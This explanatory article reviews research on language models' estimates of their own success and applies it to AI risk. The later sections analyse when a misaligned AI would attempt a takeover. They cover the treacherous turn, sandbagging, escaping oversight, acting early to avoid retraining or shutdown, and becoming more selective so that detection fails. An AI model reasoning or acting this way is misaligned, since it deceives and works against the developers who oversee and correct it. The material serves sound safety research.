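# How accurately language models estimate their own chances of success, including against human opponents

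## What it means for a model to know its own abilities

Large language models are programs that produce text, and companies now use them as agents that work through a job by themselves, running commands and editing files until they decide the job is done. Before handing over a job, a person can ask the model for the probability that it will succeed, and later compare that estimate with the result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the estimates of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 100 repairs to real software. When the model reviewed its finished repairs, it gave them an average 77% chance of being right, but only 22% were.

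A *capability self-estimate* is a model's probability that it will succeed at a specified task. The model may state it outright ("70%") or reveal it through a choice, such as turning down a bet on its own success. The question "can you do this?" has no right answer until the person asking has fixed the number of attempts, the tools, the time and what counts as success. For example, in *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave models a standard set of command-line tasks. A small model called Tmax-9B solved 55% of them with one attempt each, and 84% when it had 32 attempts at each task and needed only one success.

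A model can give a self-estimate before any attempt (*in-advance confidence*) or after it has produced its answer or finished its attempt (*after-the-fact confidence*). Gemini's 77% was after-the-fact confidence. Its in-advance confidence was worse, averaging 99%.

### What the estimate is not

A model predicting whether it will succeed at a task has less to go on than one judging a finished answer. It can inspect the finished answer, but that answer may look convincing even if it is wrong. One of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and noted that the biggest risk was an exact setting name it had no way to look up. With the finished code in view, its estimate rose to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the code failed. This is a single case, but it shows how a plausible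 answer can lead a model to overlook a valid doubt.

Knowing facts about oneself is also different from knowing one's abilities. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models who they were, and nine named their own family (GPT, Claude and so on) correctly every time. The models did badly at naming their exact versions. When GPT-5 was working out which of several models had written a text, it sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name on the grounds that no such model had been released yet. Whether or not a model knows its version number, it might be good or bad at forecasting its coding results, such as which bugs it can fix. Fluent self-description is no better as evidence of forecasting ability, since Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found in *Strangers to Themselves* that models' predictions of their own behaviour fitted other models nearly as well.

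Actual ability is the model's success rate on a task, which an evaluator measures by running the task many times. On one command-line task in Suvarna and colleagues' study, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both put their chances of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so the estimate was roughly right for the first model and far too high for the second. A weak model can still have very accurate self-estimates if it fails at nearly everything and predicts that it will.

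### Calibration and discrimination

A model's estimates of its own success can be good in two ways, and it may have one without the other. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that a well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks the model will succeed at than to tasks it will fail.

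If a model gives itself a 30% chance of success on each of ten tasks and solves three, its calibration is perfect, because its estimate matches its success rate. But it has no discrimination, because it gives the same estimate for every task, so its estimates can't help a manager decide which of the ten to give it.

Now suppose the model gives 90% to each of the three tasks it will solve and 80% to each of the seven it will fail. Its discrimination is perfect because every success ranks above every failure, but its calibration is very poor because its average estimate is 83% and its success rate is 30%. A model's *overconfidence* is its average predicted success rate minus its actual success rate, when that difference is positive. Here it is 53 percentage points.

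Poor calibration is the easier of these two faults to work around. Someone with a long enough record of the model's work can learn to read its 90% as yes and its 80% as no. No record can show which tasks will succeed when the model gives all ten the same 30%. But if those estimates are well calibrated, they are much more useful to someone who only wants to know how many of the ten will get done.

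Researchers boil these properties down to a few standard scores:

- *AUROC* measures discrimination. It is the chance that a random success was given a higher estimate than a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The flat 30s score 0.5 and the 90s and 80s score 1.
- *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between stated probability and success rate over groups of similar forecasts, weighted by group size.
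- The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting failure as 0 and success as 1. Lower is better. It responds to both properties at once, and here the flat 30s come out ahead, with 0.21 against 0.45.

### From quiz questions to long tasks

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic that distinguished two quantities. *P(True)* is the after-the-fact confidence described above, the probability a model assigns to one particular answer being correct. To measure it, the model writes an answer, then sees it again and is asked whether it is true or false. *P(IK)*, for "I know", is in-advance confidence, the probability a model assigns to answering a question correctly before it has seen any answer.

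Their best-known result is that their larger models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and that calibration improved with size. This doesn't directly measure either quantity, and it depended heavily on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse. A model can compare four listed options without being able to tell whether any of them is right.

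Models had more trouble estimating P(True), the probability that their own answer is correct, partly because they tend to find their own answers plausible. With some worked examples in the prompt, the estimates became reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were correct far more often than its answers overall.

The model needed special training to estimate P(IK). For each of a large set of trivia questions, the researchers sampled 30 of the model's answers, graded them, and trained the model to predict from the question alone how often it would be right. On new trivia questions, its predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. On other kinds of task, AUROC was higher for arithmetic but fell to 0.69 for writing short Python programs and 0.61 for filling in a missing word in a passage. Calibration on these tasks was often poor, usually because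 the model was underconfident.

P(IK) counts successes regardless of how the model achieves them. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite (non-prime) number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random, even if it knows nothing about primes. This is not a defect in a capability self-estimate, because the estimate is meant to predict whether the model will succeed, even by luck.

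Another complication is that a model trained to predict its own successes might only be learning how hard questions are in general. To test this, the researchers compared two models of the same design that had been trained on different data, using only questions that one could answer and the other could not. Each model's P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was slightly higher on the questions it could answer itself: 46% against 41% on one set, and 48% against 41% on the other. P(IK) therefore depended partly on the particular model, but the two models' estimates were still similar on questions that only one of them could answer.

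Later work studied tasks with many steps, in which a model has to read files, run commands, make changes and test them. Kaddour and colleagues renamed the quantity *P(IS)*, the "probability that I succeed". Results on these tasks have been less favourable. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found every model they tested overconfident on both short and long coding tasks, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. All three models in Suvarna and colleagues' study were overconfident, though the strongest model was the least so. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its actual success rate on all five benchmarks in the paper.

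The later studies changed the kind of model and the way of asking as well as the length of the task, so longer tasks may not be the reason the estimates got worse. Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models that had only been through their initial training on text, and read the probabilities off the models' internal outputs. The later studies mostly ask finished assistants to write down a number. Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed that models looked badly calibrated after the further training that turns them into assistants, though in their case a simple correction largely fixed it.

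### Fixed tasks and contests

All of these studies used *fixed tasks*. A bug, for example, does not get harder to fix because a model is working on it. In Suvarna and colleagues' study, each of the 32 attempts started in a fresh copy of the same computer environment, so the problem was the same every time and the estimate can be compared with a definite success rate.

In a *contest*, the difficulty depends on an opponent who adapts. Examples are negotiations, games, and attempts to get something past a person whose job is to catch it. A human opponent who has seen a trick can't be made to forget it, so the same attempt can't be repeated under the same conditions.

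To estimate its chance of success in a contest, a model has to judge both itself and the other side, including how the other side will respond to what it does. Suppose a model tries to hide flaws in computer code from human reviewers. Half of the reviewers are hasty and miss nine flaws in ten, while the other half are careful and miss one in ten. If the model gives itself a 50% chance every time, it is calibrated but has no discrimination. To do better, it would have to tell hasty reviewers from careful ones using whatever it can observe about them. If someone then finds a flaw and all the reviewers become careful as a result, the model's chance of success drops from 50% to 10%, even though its ability to hide flaws hasn't changed. An estimate based on its past record would now be 40 percentage points too high.

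Competing against an opponent allows a kind of error that fixed tasks do not, called *overplacement*, which is an exaggerated belief about how well one does compared with others. Michael and colleagues note that psychologists distinguish it from overestimation (thinking you are better than you are) and overprecision (being too certain that you know the truth). A model could forecast its results on fixed tasks perfectly and still overplace itself by underrating its opponent. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) looked for overplacement by having models answer questions in the role of an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person, and comparing their confidence in each role. Because these people were imaginary and did not compete with the model, we can learn little from the comparison about contests with real opponents.

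A model should attempt a task only if its estimated chance of success is above the *decision threshold*, the probability of success above which an attempt is worth the risk of failure. If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 90%. An overconfident model will attempt some tasks it should have declined.

*Sandbagging* means deliberately scoring below one's ability on an evaluation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model did worse with a warning in its instructions than without one. The warning was that the model would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. Sandbagging would invalidate any check on a model's self-estimates, because the measured success rate would understate the model's ability.

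A *safety case* sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) are among those who want AI developers to adopt it. One argument they sketch is that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. For harms that people would try to prevent, this is a claim about how a contest between the system and those people would turn out.

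## Why the estimate matters when people would resist

A bad forecast about a bug fix usually wastes some time. Forecasts matter more when people would try to stop the attempt and would act against the model if they caught it. The main worry is a model with aims that its developers oppose. Aims here don't require feelings. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which aimed for checkmate in that it picked the moves that best fitted a plan for getting there. A model with an opposed aim would also have to pick its moves, partly by estimating whether each would work.

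Most of the argument is theoretical, and the measurements that bear on it come from coding tasks with no opponent.

### The decision threshold

Suppose an attempt brings a gain *r* if it succeeds and a loss *c* if it fails, both measured against not trying. If the chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worth *pr* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive, and the attempt worth making, when *p* is greater than *c*/(*r* + *c*), the decision threshold. The threshold is 50% when the gain and loss are equal, and 90% in the earlier example, where the loss is nine times the gain.

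A model working against its developers would often need a high chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, because developers who catch it can shut it down, retrain it and watch later models more closely.

Waiting can be valuable because a model that holds back now may get a better chance later. If waiting is worth *w*, attempting is better than waiting only when *p* is greater than (*c* + *w*)/(*r* + *c*). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, a value of 0.5 for waiting raises the threshold from 90% to 95%. If waiting would leave the model worse off, *w* is negative and the threshold falls.

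### Acting too early, holding back, and waiting

The formula needs the true chance of success, but the model has only its estimate. If the threshold is 90% and a model with a true chance of 40% puts its chance at 95%, it will act, and it will fail six times in ten. The average loss per attempt will be five times the gain from a success.

Errors of this size are realistic, at least on tasks without an opponent. With the same 90% threshold, the estimates Gemini 3 Pro made in advance would have led it to attempt nearly all of its software repairs. Only 22% of the repairs were right, so the average loss would have been about 6.8 times the value of a success.

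A model that overrates itself in this way would make early attempts, and most would fail where people could see them. Developers would then get a warning while the model was still too weak to win, but Karnofsky worries about how they would respond. If they catch a model deceiving them and penalise it, they may teach it "Never engage in deception that might get noticed". The same thing can happen after release. When developers retrain or switch off the systems they catch embezzling money, for example, the systems left in use are better at avoiding detection. Incidents become rarer and most people relax, although the systems may only have become more selective about when to act.

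An AI that launches a takeover plan too soon could also kill hundreds of millions of people and still lose (Sotala, 2018). *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* separates the power to take over the world from the power to cause a catastrophe, defined as serious damage on a global scale with ten million or more deaths. It adds that the disorder after a catastrophe could make it harder for institutions to cope with the next dangerous system.

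Now suppose instead that the model's true chance of success is 95%, but it estimates 60% and does nothing. Its behaviour would be hard to distinguish from that of a model that has no opposed aims or one that lacks the ability. A direct test of its ability might reveal the difference, provided the model did not sandbag. This safety is fragile because it depends on a mistake that more training or experience could correct without making the model any more capable.

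A model that judges its chances well would cooperate while they were below 90% and act once they rose above it. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this the *treacherous turn*. An AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" when it is strong enough. In his story, self-driving cars and military drones have fewer accidents over the years as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in a sandbox (a closed-off test environment). It behaves well, in line with the trend, so they let it out, and the trend reverses.

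The system's aims need not change. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do that is to give helpful answers and earn money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. It goes ahead if nobody can stop it, and otherwise hides the idea until nobody can. Good behaviour while people are in charge is therefore weak evidence of how a system would behave afterwards. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters before he gave up the throne.

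However, to wait without making any early attempts, an AI would need both good self-estimates and an aim for which small gains are not worth the risk. Sotala points out that an AI might turn on its developers just to gain some autonomy, or to protect itself against more powerful AIs. An AI with less to lose from failure would act at a lower chance of success, and therefore sooner. If opposed aims grow gradually from one generation of models to the next, developers would probably also see some clumsy attempts at small gains before they encountered a system able to wait for a large one.

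### What self-knowledge is worth

In July 2025, before the study of coding tasks described earlier, Barkan and colleagues used an analogy to contract work to quantify how much a model that has to choose when to act would gain from more accurate self-estimates. The model can accept or decline each of a series of coding contracts, earning 1 for success and losing 1 for failure. The researchers weighted the tasks so that each model could solve exactly half of them. With perfect self-knowledge, a model would accept only the half it could solve and earn an average of 0.5 per contract offered. A model that accepted every contract, or accepted them at random, would earn an average of 0.

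The researchers asked each model for its chance of solving each task, then used a rule to choose contracts for it. At equal stakes, the rule accepted any contract with an estimate above 0.5. GPT-4.1's estimates were all above that threshold, so the rule accepted every contract. Half of them failed, and the profit was zero. The researchers then used the actual results to find the threshold that would have earned the most. For GPT-4.1 it was 0.97, which would have raised the profit to about 0.1 per contract.

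The rise from 0 to 0.1 measures what GPT-4.1 lost through poor calibration. It could not earn most of the possible profit, the part between 0.1 and 0.5, because of weak discrimination. It gave very high estimates to many tasks it could not do, and no threshold can separate those from the tasks it could do.

Even the corrected threshold helped only when the mix of contracts was neither very easy nor very hard. Accepting every contract is already close to the best policy for a model that can solve almost all of them, as is declining every contract for a model that can solve almost none. A model that is poor at distinguishing the contracts it can solve from those it can't can improve only a little on either policy.

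Sandbagging depends on self-knowledge in a different way, because a model aiming to score somewhat below its ability has to predict how many items it would get right if it tried. If it is overconfident, it will also fail items it was trying to pass. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfident models would score far below their target, which would make the sandbagging easier to notice. The effect disappears if a model can solve every item in the test, because it then can't overestimate how many it would get right. They therefore recommend that tests include very hard items.

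In a third scenario, about a model escaping human oversight, many models estimated their own chances of success well enough to make the modelled risk higher than if they had chosen at random.

All three scenarios used estimates on short Python tasks, and nobody was trying to make the models fail. The models also dated from 2025 or earlier. In the December study, Barkan and colleagues concluded that poor self-knowledge limited the risk from models of that time, but warned that calibration could improve rapidly. Among the three families they compared on short tasks, only Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend towards better estimates.

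### Which system would act first

The cases so far involve one system. If many systems could each make an attempt, the timing of the first attempt depends on the most optimistic one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies this problem for people who all want the best for everyone but disagree about what that is. One example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin expected "a few rabbits" to do little harm, but they became the country's most hated pest.

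Suppose a step is a bad idea, and each of *N* people has a chance *q* of wrongly judging it a good one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them takes the step is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. In one of the paper's examples, a single person would take the bad step about 16% of the time, and with four people the chance that at least one does is about half.

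The same reasoning applies to AI systems considering an attempt that people would resist. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of success and acts only if it estimates that chance at 50% or more. Suppose also that the estimates are normally distributed around 10%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. (This allows some impossible estimates below zero, but only the high ones matter here.) A system then acts if its estimate is at least two standard deviations too high, which happens 2.3% of the time. Among 50 independent systems, the chance that at least one acts is about 68%. Any system that acts has overestimated its chance of success by at least 40 points, and nine in ten such attempts will fail.

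So the first system to act is likely to be one that overrates itself, and the first attempt people see may come from a system with little chance of success. That attempt would be a poor guide to how dangerous the systems that haven't acted are. This conclusion depends on all the systems being weak. If one of them had a true 60% chance of success, with the same spread of errors, it would act about 69% of the time and could well be the first.

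Sufficiently rational agents can correct for the curse. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, because the winner is often the person who most overestimated what the item is worth. A careful bidder reasons that winning would mean everyone else had thought it worth less, and bids lower to allow for that. In Bostrom and colleagues' version of the problem, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate of the value is above zero. The best cut-off rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two agents and to 1 with four.

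An AI system might make the same correction, but the original model only loosely describes its situation. The system would need some idea of how many others were in a position to act. The agents in the original model also share a goal, so each suffers from anyone's mistake, while AI systems with different aims might care only about their own results. If the systems all faced the same human defences, the others' inaction would still suggest that those defences were strong. It would be less informative for a system whose chances depended mainly on abilities the others lacked.

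The larger weakness in the 68% figure is that it assumes the copies' errors are independent. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and internal settings, so they will tend to make the same mistake if they see the same evidence. If their errors were identical, the chance that any of them acted would still be 2.3%, but all 50 would act together. If half of the variance in the errors were common to every copy, the chance that at least one acted would be about 30%. The errors of real copies would fall somewhere between independent and identical, because the copies work on different jobs and see different things.

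Models from different companies may also share errors. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, so in a realistic version of the example the estimates would centre above the true chance of success. If they centred on 30% instead of 10%, a single system would act 16% of the time, and at least one of 50 otherwise independent systems would almost certainly act.

### Would a model wait for good odds?

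Everything above assumes that a model acts when its estimate passes a high threshold. A model might instead act at poor odds because it expects to lose its chance. If developers are about to replace it with a model that has different aims, waiting might be nearly as bad for it as getting caught, say a loss of 8 rather than 9. If success is a gain of 1, as before, the threshold is then (9 − 8)/10, so a 10% chance of success is enough to break even.

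Sotala describes two AIs that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer either one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act despite a low chance of success if waiting would lower it further. In a scenario he names "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems of modest ability act this way, and some cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. *Can the AI afford to wait?* adds that a model can have a reason to act early even without a rival, because its developers keep training it and further training might change the aim it was waiting to pursue. If models recognize this risk, takeover attempts may come from earlier and less capable systems than the treacherous turn would suggest.

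This makes early failures harder to interpret. A failed attempt could come from a model that overestimated its chances at 95%, or from one that accurately put them at 15%. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know what each model expected to happen if it waited.

Bostrom considers an AI with the opposite expectation. If it predicts that its developers will build a successor with a similar goal, it may have little reason to avoid being shut down. It might even malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something and place more trust in the next system. Such a model would lose little if an attempt failed, but it also has little reason to hurry, and an attempt that alarmed the developers would hurt its successor's chances. Its choice depends mainly on how closely it expects later models to share its goal. That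 expectation concerns other systems and the developers' plans, so a test of how well a model estimates its own capabilities does not measure it.

A second objection is that a model may break a rule without weighing its odds at all, either out of habit or because something in its instructions triggered it. The best evidence against this comes from Barkan and colleagues' later experiment, in which models themselves decided whether to accept contracts and made choices that were roughly rational given their own estimates. But the researchers had asked the models for a probability and told them exactly what success and failure would bring, and a model in the middle of a long job gets no such prompt.

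Karnofsky's argument about training weakens this objection. If developers keep penalising the misbehaviour they detect, the misbehaviour that remains will be the kind they tend to miss. A model trained this way could act as if it were weighing its chances without calculating anything. Its stated estimates might then be a poor guide to when it would act, and testers would have to examine its choices as well.

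A model may also be wrong about its own aims. It might behave well as an assistant but very badly in some situation it has never encountered, and be unable to foresee that situation or predict what it would do there. Its overseers could know more than it does if they have tested it in staged versions of such situations. This is *unknowing misalignment*, in which the model is less confident than its overseers that it will do serious harm. Blandfort and Pawar's results on self-prediction make it at least plausible.

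A model that doesn't yet know what it is inclined to do has no secret plan, so it has no reason to estimate the plan's chances or wait for the right time. That rules out the treacherous turn in its usual form, at least until the model discovers its inclinations, but it doesn't make the model safe. The model may be very good at hacking or persuasion while knowing little about itself, and asking about its intentions wouldn't reveal the danger, because it would honestly report good ones. If it suspected that its aims might change, it could also start gathering resources now to keep its options open. Overseers who rely on self-estimates to predict when a model will act would miss these risks.

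### When a person supplies the aim

These objections do not apply to misuse, where a human attacker supplies the aim and the model needs no hidden goals or interest in its own survival. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent told to carry out a cyberattack. A failed action can lead the defenders to detect the attack, so an agent that can predict its failures is more dangerous than an equally skilled agent that cannot.

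Suppose two tools can each carry out three of ten possible steps. The first attempts steps at random and probably fails early. The second identifies the three that will work and attempts only those. A test that only counted the steps each tool could perform would rate them the same.

An attacker can also correct for some of a tool's faults. The corrected threshold for GPT-4.1 required a record of its past results, which the model did not have when it made its estimates. A person who had used the tool long enough would have that record and could learn to ignore any estimate below 97%. Overconfidence therefore offers less protection against misuse than against a model acting alone. Weak discrimination offers more protection against misuse than overconfidence does, because the attacker would need another way to tell which steps would work.

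The same ability is useful in ordinary work, where people want an assistant that declines jobs it would get wrong, so developers have good commercial reasons to improve it.

### When both sides misjudge

People who might resist a model also estimate their own chances of winning, and conflict can depend on whether the two sides' estimates are compatible. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. In his example, two sides are dividing $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if both are certain of winning, each values fighting at $80. No split of $100 gives both sides that much, so they fight.

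Moderate optimism doesn't always prevent a deal. With these costs, some split will satisfy both sides unless their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%. If each puts its chance at 65%, each wants at least $45, so they can still agree. The more a fight would cost, the more overconfident the two sides can be and still settle.

If one side has a true 10% chance of winning, the other has 90%, and both know this, the weaker side expects to lose $10 by fighting and will accept almost any offer, while the stronger side wants at least $70. But if the weaker side thinks its chance is 60%, it wants at least $40, and no split satisfies both. The stronger side then ends up in a fight even though its own estimate was correct. Accurate self-estimates can therefore prevent some conflicts, even though they would also help a model choose when to fight.

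Fearon did not think misjudgement was a full explanation. Two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, and if their information differs, they could share it. He argued that they don't because each side knows things about its own strength and has reasons to misrepresent them to get a better deal. Sandbagging would be an example, since a model that hides its ability misleads its developers about its strength.

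*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this theory to future AI systems that have roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours, and the ability to reason about what an opponent will do. Goldstein thinks the odds would be unusually hard to estimate because there would be no earlier war to learn from, some weapons that work on people would be useless against software, and nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory.

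Goldstein acknowledges that uncertainty alone need not lead to disagreement, because both sides might be unsure in the same way. He gives further reasons to expect their estimates to differ. AI systems and people may analyse the same evidence differently. Some people may assume that AI will always be obedient, and so put their own chance of winning at 100% and see nothing to negotiate. Bluffing may also work better than usual when nobody is sure what the AI can do.

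His assumptions limit the argument's reach, because a system much weaker than humanity poses little risk of war and a vastly stronger one has little reason to bargain. A settlement could still be relevant well before AI systems are nearly as powerful as a state. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses agreements with early models whose aims secretly conflict with people's. Such agreements could help people prevent later takeover attempts by more dangerous models. A model that greatly overrated its chances of success would ask for more than its developers had reason to give.

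Goldstein recommends putting more effort into measuring what AI systems can do, which would at least narrow the disagreement. But he describes another cause of war that would remain even if both sides knew the odds exactly. If people expect an AI to become much stronger, they cannot trust it to keep to a bargain that reflects its strength today. This gives people a reason to strike while they are ahead, and the AI a reason to strike before they do.

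## Getting an estimate from the model

A model's estimate of its own chances of success depends on when the tester asks, how they word the question, and whether they take the estimate from the model's words, its choices or the activity inside its network.

### When to ask

Someone deciding whether to give a model a task needs an estimate made before the attempt. An estimate made during the attempt can help them decide whether to let the model continue, and one made afterward helps them decide whether a person should check the work.

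Barkan and colleagues gave each model up to 70 commands for a software repair. After every command, they told the model how many it had used and asked how likely it was to eventually fix the problem. The agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead writes a number from 0 to 100 with each action. The number is a forecast for the whole task, because a long task often has several reasonable next steps and nobody could mark one of them right or wrong on its own.

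Forecasts made partway through a task can look better than they are. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tried two repairs ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that always gives the first repair a 90% chance and the second 10% has an AUROC of 0.9 over the 20 attempts. But within each repair its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every attempt the same chance. When the researchers compared attempts at the same task, automatic monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in the work. They did not test the agents' own stated estimates, but those could have the same weakness.

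It can also be hard to get an estimate before the attempt, because reasoning models write out private working before they reply. If a tester asks one whether it could write a short Python function, it can write and check the function in that working, then "predict" success. The tester then gets the model's confidence after an attempt instead of before it. Telling the model not to solve the problem may not prevent this, and the tester often can't see whether the model complied.

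One remedy is to switch the reasoning off, as Barkan and colleagues did for their short tasks. The model then gives its estimate before working on the task, but the estimate describes a weaker version of the model than most people would use on a hard problem. The other remedy is to leave the reasoning on and choose tasks that the model can't solve by reasoning alone, such as the software repairs, but these take longer to run. One pass through the short tasks took Barkan and colleagues at most half an hour, while the repairs took up to six hours.

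Models keep getting better at solving long problems in their reasoning, so they may soon be able to solve even long tasks before giving an estimate. Withholding something the model needs is safer than relying on the task's length. Suvarna and colleagues gave their models only the task description when asking for an estimate, with no access to the computer environment. Without that access, a model can reason about a bug but can't test a fix.

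### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask for a probability. A question that fixes the conditions might read:

> Below is a bug report. Later you will get one attempt to fix the bug, using a Linux command line and the program's code, with no internet access. You will have 60 minutes. The attempt succeeds only if the program then passes all 25 of our tests, which you will not see. Do not start work now. How likely are you to succeed, from 0% to 100%? Reply with the number only.

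Suvarna and colleagues asked a shorter question, telling the model only that it would work in a terminal (a command-line environment). The missing details can greatly affect how many tasks a model solves. Qwen3.5-9B solved 43% of one set of tasks when one program passed its commands to the computer, and 25% when another did. If it had given the same estimates both times, its overconfidence would have differed by 18 percentage points.

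The wording of the prompt can also bias the model's answer. For the short tasks, Barkan and colleagues warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". This encourages care, but a model might respond by lowering its estimate, so that the number reflects its attitude to risk as well as its chance of success. For the software repairs, they told the models that the test measured the accuracy of their estimates, not whether they succeeded. This instruction is better for measuring calibration.

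A model may give a different estimate each time someone asks, so Suvarna and colleagues collected five estimates per task, at a setting that lets replies vary, and averaged them. If single estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, averages of five have a standard deviation of about 4.5. Averaging does not remove a bias that all five estimates share, so an overconfident model's average will still be too high.

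### Bets and the Delegate Game

A tester can also offer the model a bet and infer the estimate from its choice. Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. If a model cared only about average profit, accepting a contract implied that it estimated its chance of success at above 50%.

One choice shows only whether the estimate is above or below the threshold, but a tester can narrow the range by changing the stakes. Suppose a model accepts when a failure costs as much as a success pays, but declines when a failure costs four times as much. It is acting as if its chance of success were between 50% and 80%. The dollars are imaginary, so the method works only if the model chooses as if they were real.

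Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used choices for another reason. Models have read a vast amount of human writing about self-doubt and confidence, and can produce convincing remarks about themselves without consulting anything internal. Psychologists face a related problem with animals, which can't report their confidence at all, so they let the animal skip a trial when it is unsure. Ackerman's version for language models is the *Delegate Game*:

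1. The model answers every question in a baseline test, and the researcher records which answers are right.
2. The model sees 50 other questions from the same source, with its own answers and a note of whether a simulated teammate got each one right. This shows it how good the teammate is.
3. For each new question, the model either answers or hands the question to the teammate. Its goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.
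4. The researcher compares these choices with the baseline test. A model that knows its own abilities should keep the questions it got right and hand over the ones it got wrong.

The model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is higher than the teammate's past accuracy, for example above 40% if the teammate has been right 40% of the time.

Ackerman tested 17 models on science and factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. A model might do well in this game by spotting questions that look hard for anyone, so he controlled for features such as topic and length. For some models, he also controlled for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then measured how strongly the remaining variation in the choices was related to the baseline results, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Many models scored above zero,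 but the highest score was only 0.3.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, reports a simpler correlation that does not remove the effect of surface features. The highest value was 0.32. At that value, a model that knew half the answers and kept half the questions would keep 66% of the questions whose answers it knew and 34% of the others.

Baseline results are a crude measure of confidence, since a model can guess correctly or make a slip. For models whose answer probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured how evenly each model spread its probability across the options in the baseline test. A nearly even spread suggests that the model is unsure. This measure was more closely related to the models' choices, reaching almost 0.5 for the best model.

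If a model hands over the right questions, its team should do better than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, by 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short-answer factual ones. In most cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member alone.

Some of the failures had little to do with self-knowledge. Several models, especially OpenAI's, were reluctant to hand over questions even to a teammate with a perfect record. The interim report found much the same pattern of over- and under-confidence in a version where models could pass on a question instead, so misjudging the teammate was probably not the cause. Several models also followed misleading cues, such as handing over more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

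Even so, the models' choices seem more informative than what they say about their confidence. When Ackerman asked for confidence ratings, the ratings were more closely tied than the choices to how hard a question looked, and in most cases less closely tied to the model's uncertainty in the baseline test. The explanations that models volunteered could be even less informative. Claude Opus 4.1, which had not been told whether any of its answers were right, claimed a score of 22% when handing over one question and 64% when keeping another.

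Each choice in the game gives only a yes or no, not a probability. A tester could narrow the range of the model's estimate by varying the teammate's accuracy, as with the stakes of a bet, but would have to allow for the model's general reluctance to delegate. The game also tests how well the model judges when to rely on a partner, which is different from judging whether an opponent will win.

### Reading the estimate from activations

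Testers can also get an estimate from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of from its words or choices. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) did this with six openly available models.

Researchers recorded each model's activations at the end of each trivia question, before it began its answer, and later marked the answer right or wrong. They then subtracted the average activations for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right. The result defines a direction. The further a new question's activations lie in that direction, the more likely the model is to answer correctly.

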